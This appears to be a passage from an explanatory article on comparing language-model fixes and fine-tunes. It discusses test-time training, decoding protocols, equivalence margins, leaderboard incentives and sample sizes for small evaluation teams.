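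Wang and Heckel's alternative trains a model on one solved example and then on the test questions themselves, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. This training almost eliminated the average lead of 27 points that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had over their base model. The method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. But the 27 points came from earlier papers' own figures, so the before-and-after comparison isn't matched. The alternative is also a form of reinforcement learning, as are several of the fixes it evaluates. Training the base model to the level of those fixes suggests that the gains are easy to reproduce, but a user who downloads the untrained model won't get them.

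Training the candidates before testing them makes sense if the developer plans to fine-tune the chosen model anyway. If the product will use the fix as it stands, direct testing is better, because extra training could repair the fault that separates the candidates. Zhang and colleagues also recommend direct testing for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

Tuning every model before the test may also discourage companies from gaming public leaderboards. *Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, this tuning creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality.

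### When the protocols disagree

If the claim is about performance in deployment, the team should choose the fix that scores best under the deployment protocol and use the other scores for diagnosis. If a fix scores high under restricted decoding but low in free generation, that suggests a problem with format, length or competing tokens. The team can try adding a mask or more training, but the original fix combined with either one is a new fix and needs its own test.

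Some products use more than one protocol. In the worked example, A led by 6 points under restricted scoring and B by 9 in free generation. If a share *w* of requests asks for a restricted answer, A is better overall when

6w > 9(1 − w),

which means when *w* is above 60%. Without a known share, a plain average of the two scores assumes an even split that may not match anyone's use. It is better to publish both rankings.

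Often the intervals are too wide to tell whether the protocols disagree. To show that two fixes are equally good, the team has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and check that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. It isn't enough for the interval to include zero. Khoeurn and colleagues chose a margin of 0.15 on their scale. MARO and the simple system counted as equally correct when the judge was given only the answers (−0.133 to +0.110), but not when it was also given the intermediate steps (−0.057 to +0.177).

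### What a small team can omit

A small team does not need probes, training before the test, or a grid of 24 protocols. It can usually limit the comparison to the unmodified model and the two or three most promising fixes, each tested under the deployment protocol and one contrasting protocol. It can also skip repeated training runs for fixes that involve no training, and a second judge for tasks with exact answers.

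Restricted scoring is a quick first screen if the product outputs a single token chosen from the full vocabulary, because a fix can't score higher when choosing from the full vocabulary than it does under restricted scoring. For a product that writes text, this screen could eliminate the best fix, so the team should test every fix on at least a small sample in free generation before rejecting any.

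It should keep the paired test and the retest on fresh questions, and have enough questions to detect the difference it cares about. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

2.8 × √(share of questions on which the fixes differ ÷ number of questions).

If two fixes differ on a quarter of the questions, a team can detect a gap of about 6 points with 500 questions and about 3 points with 2,000. A team that can run only 100 questions can detect a gap of about 14 points and should treat any smaller gap as undecided.
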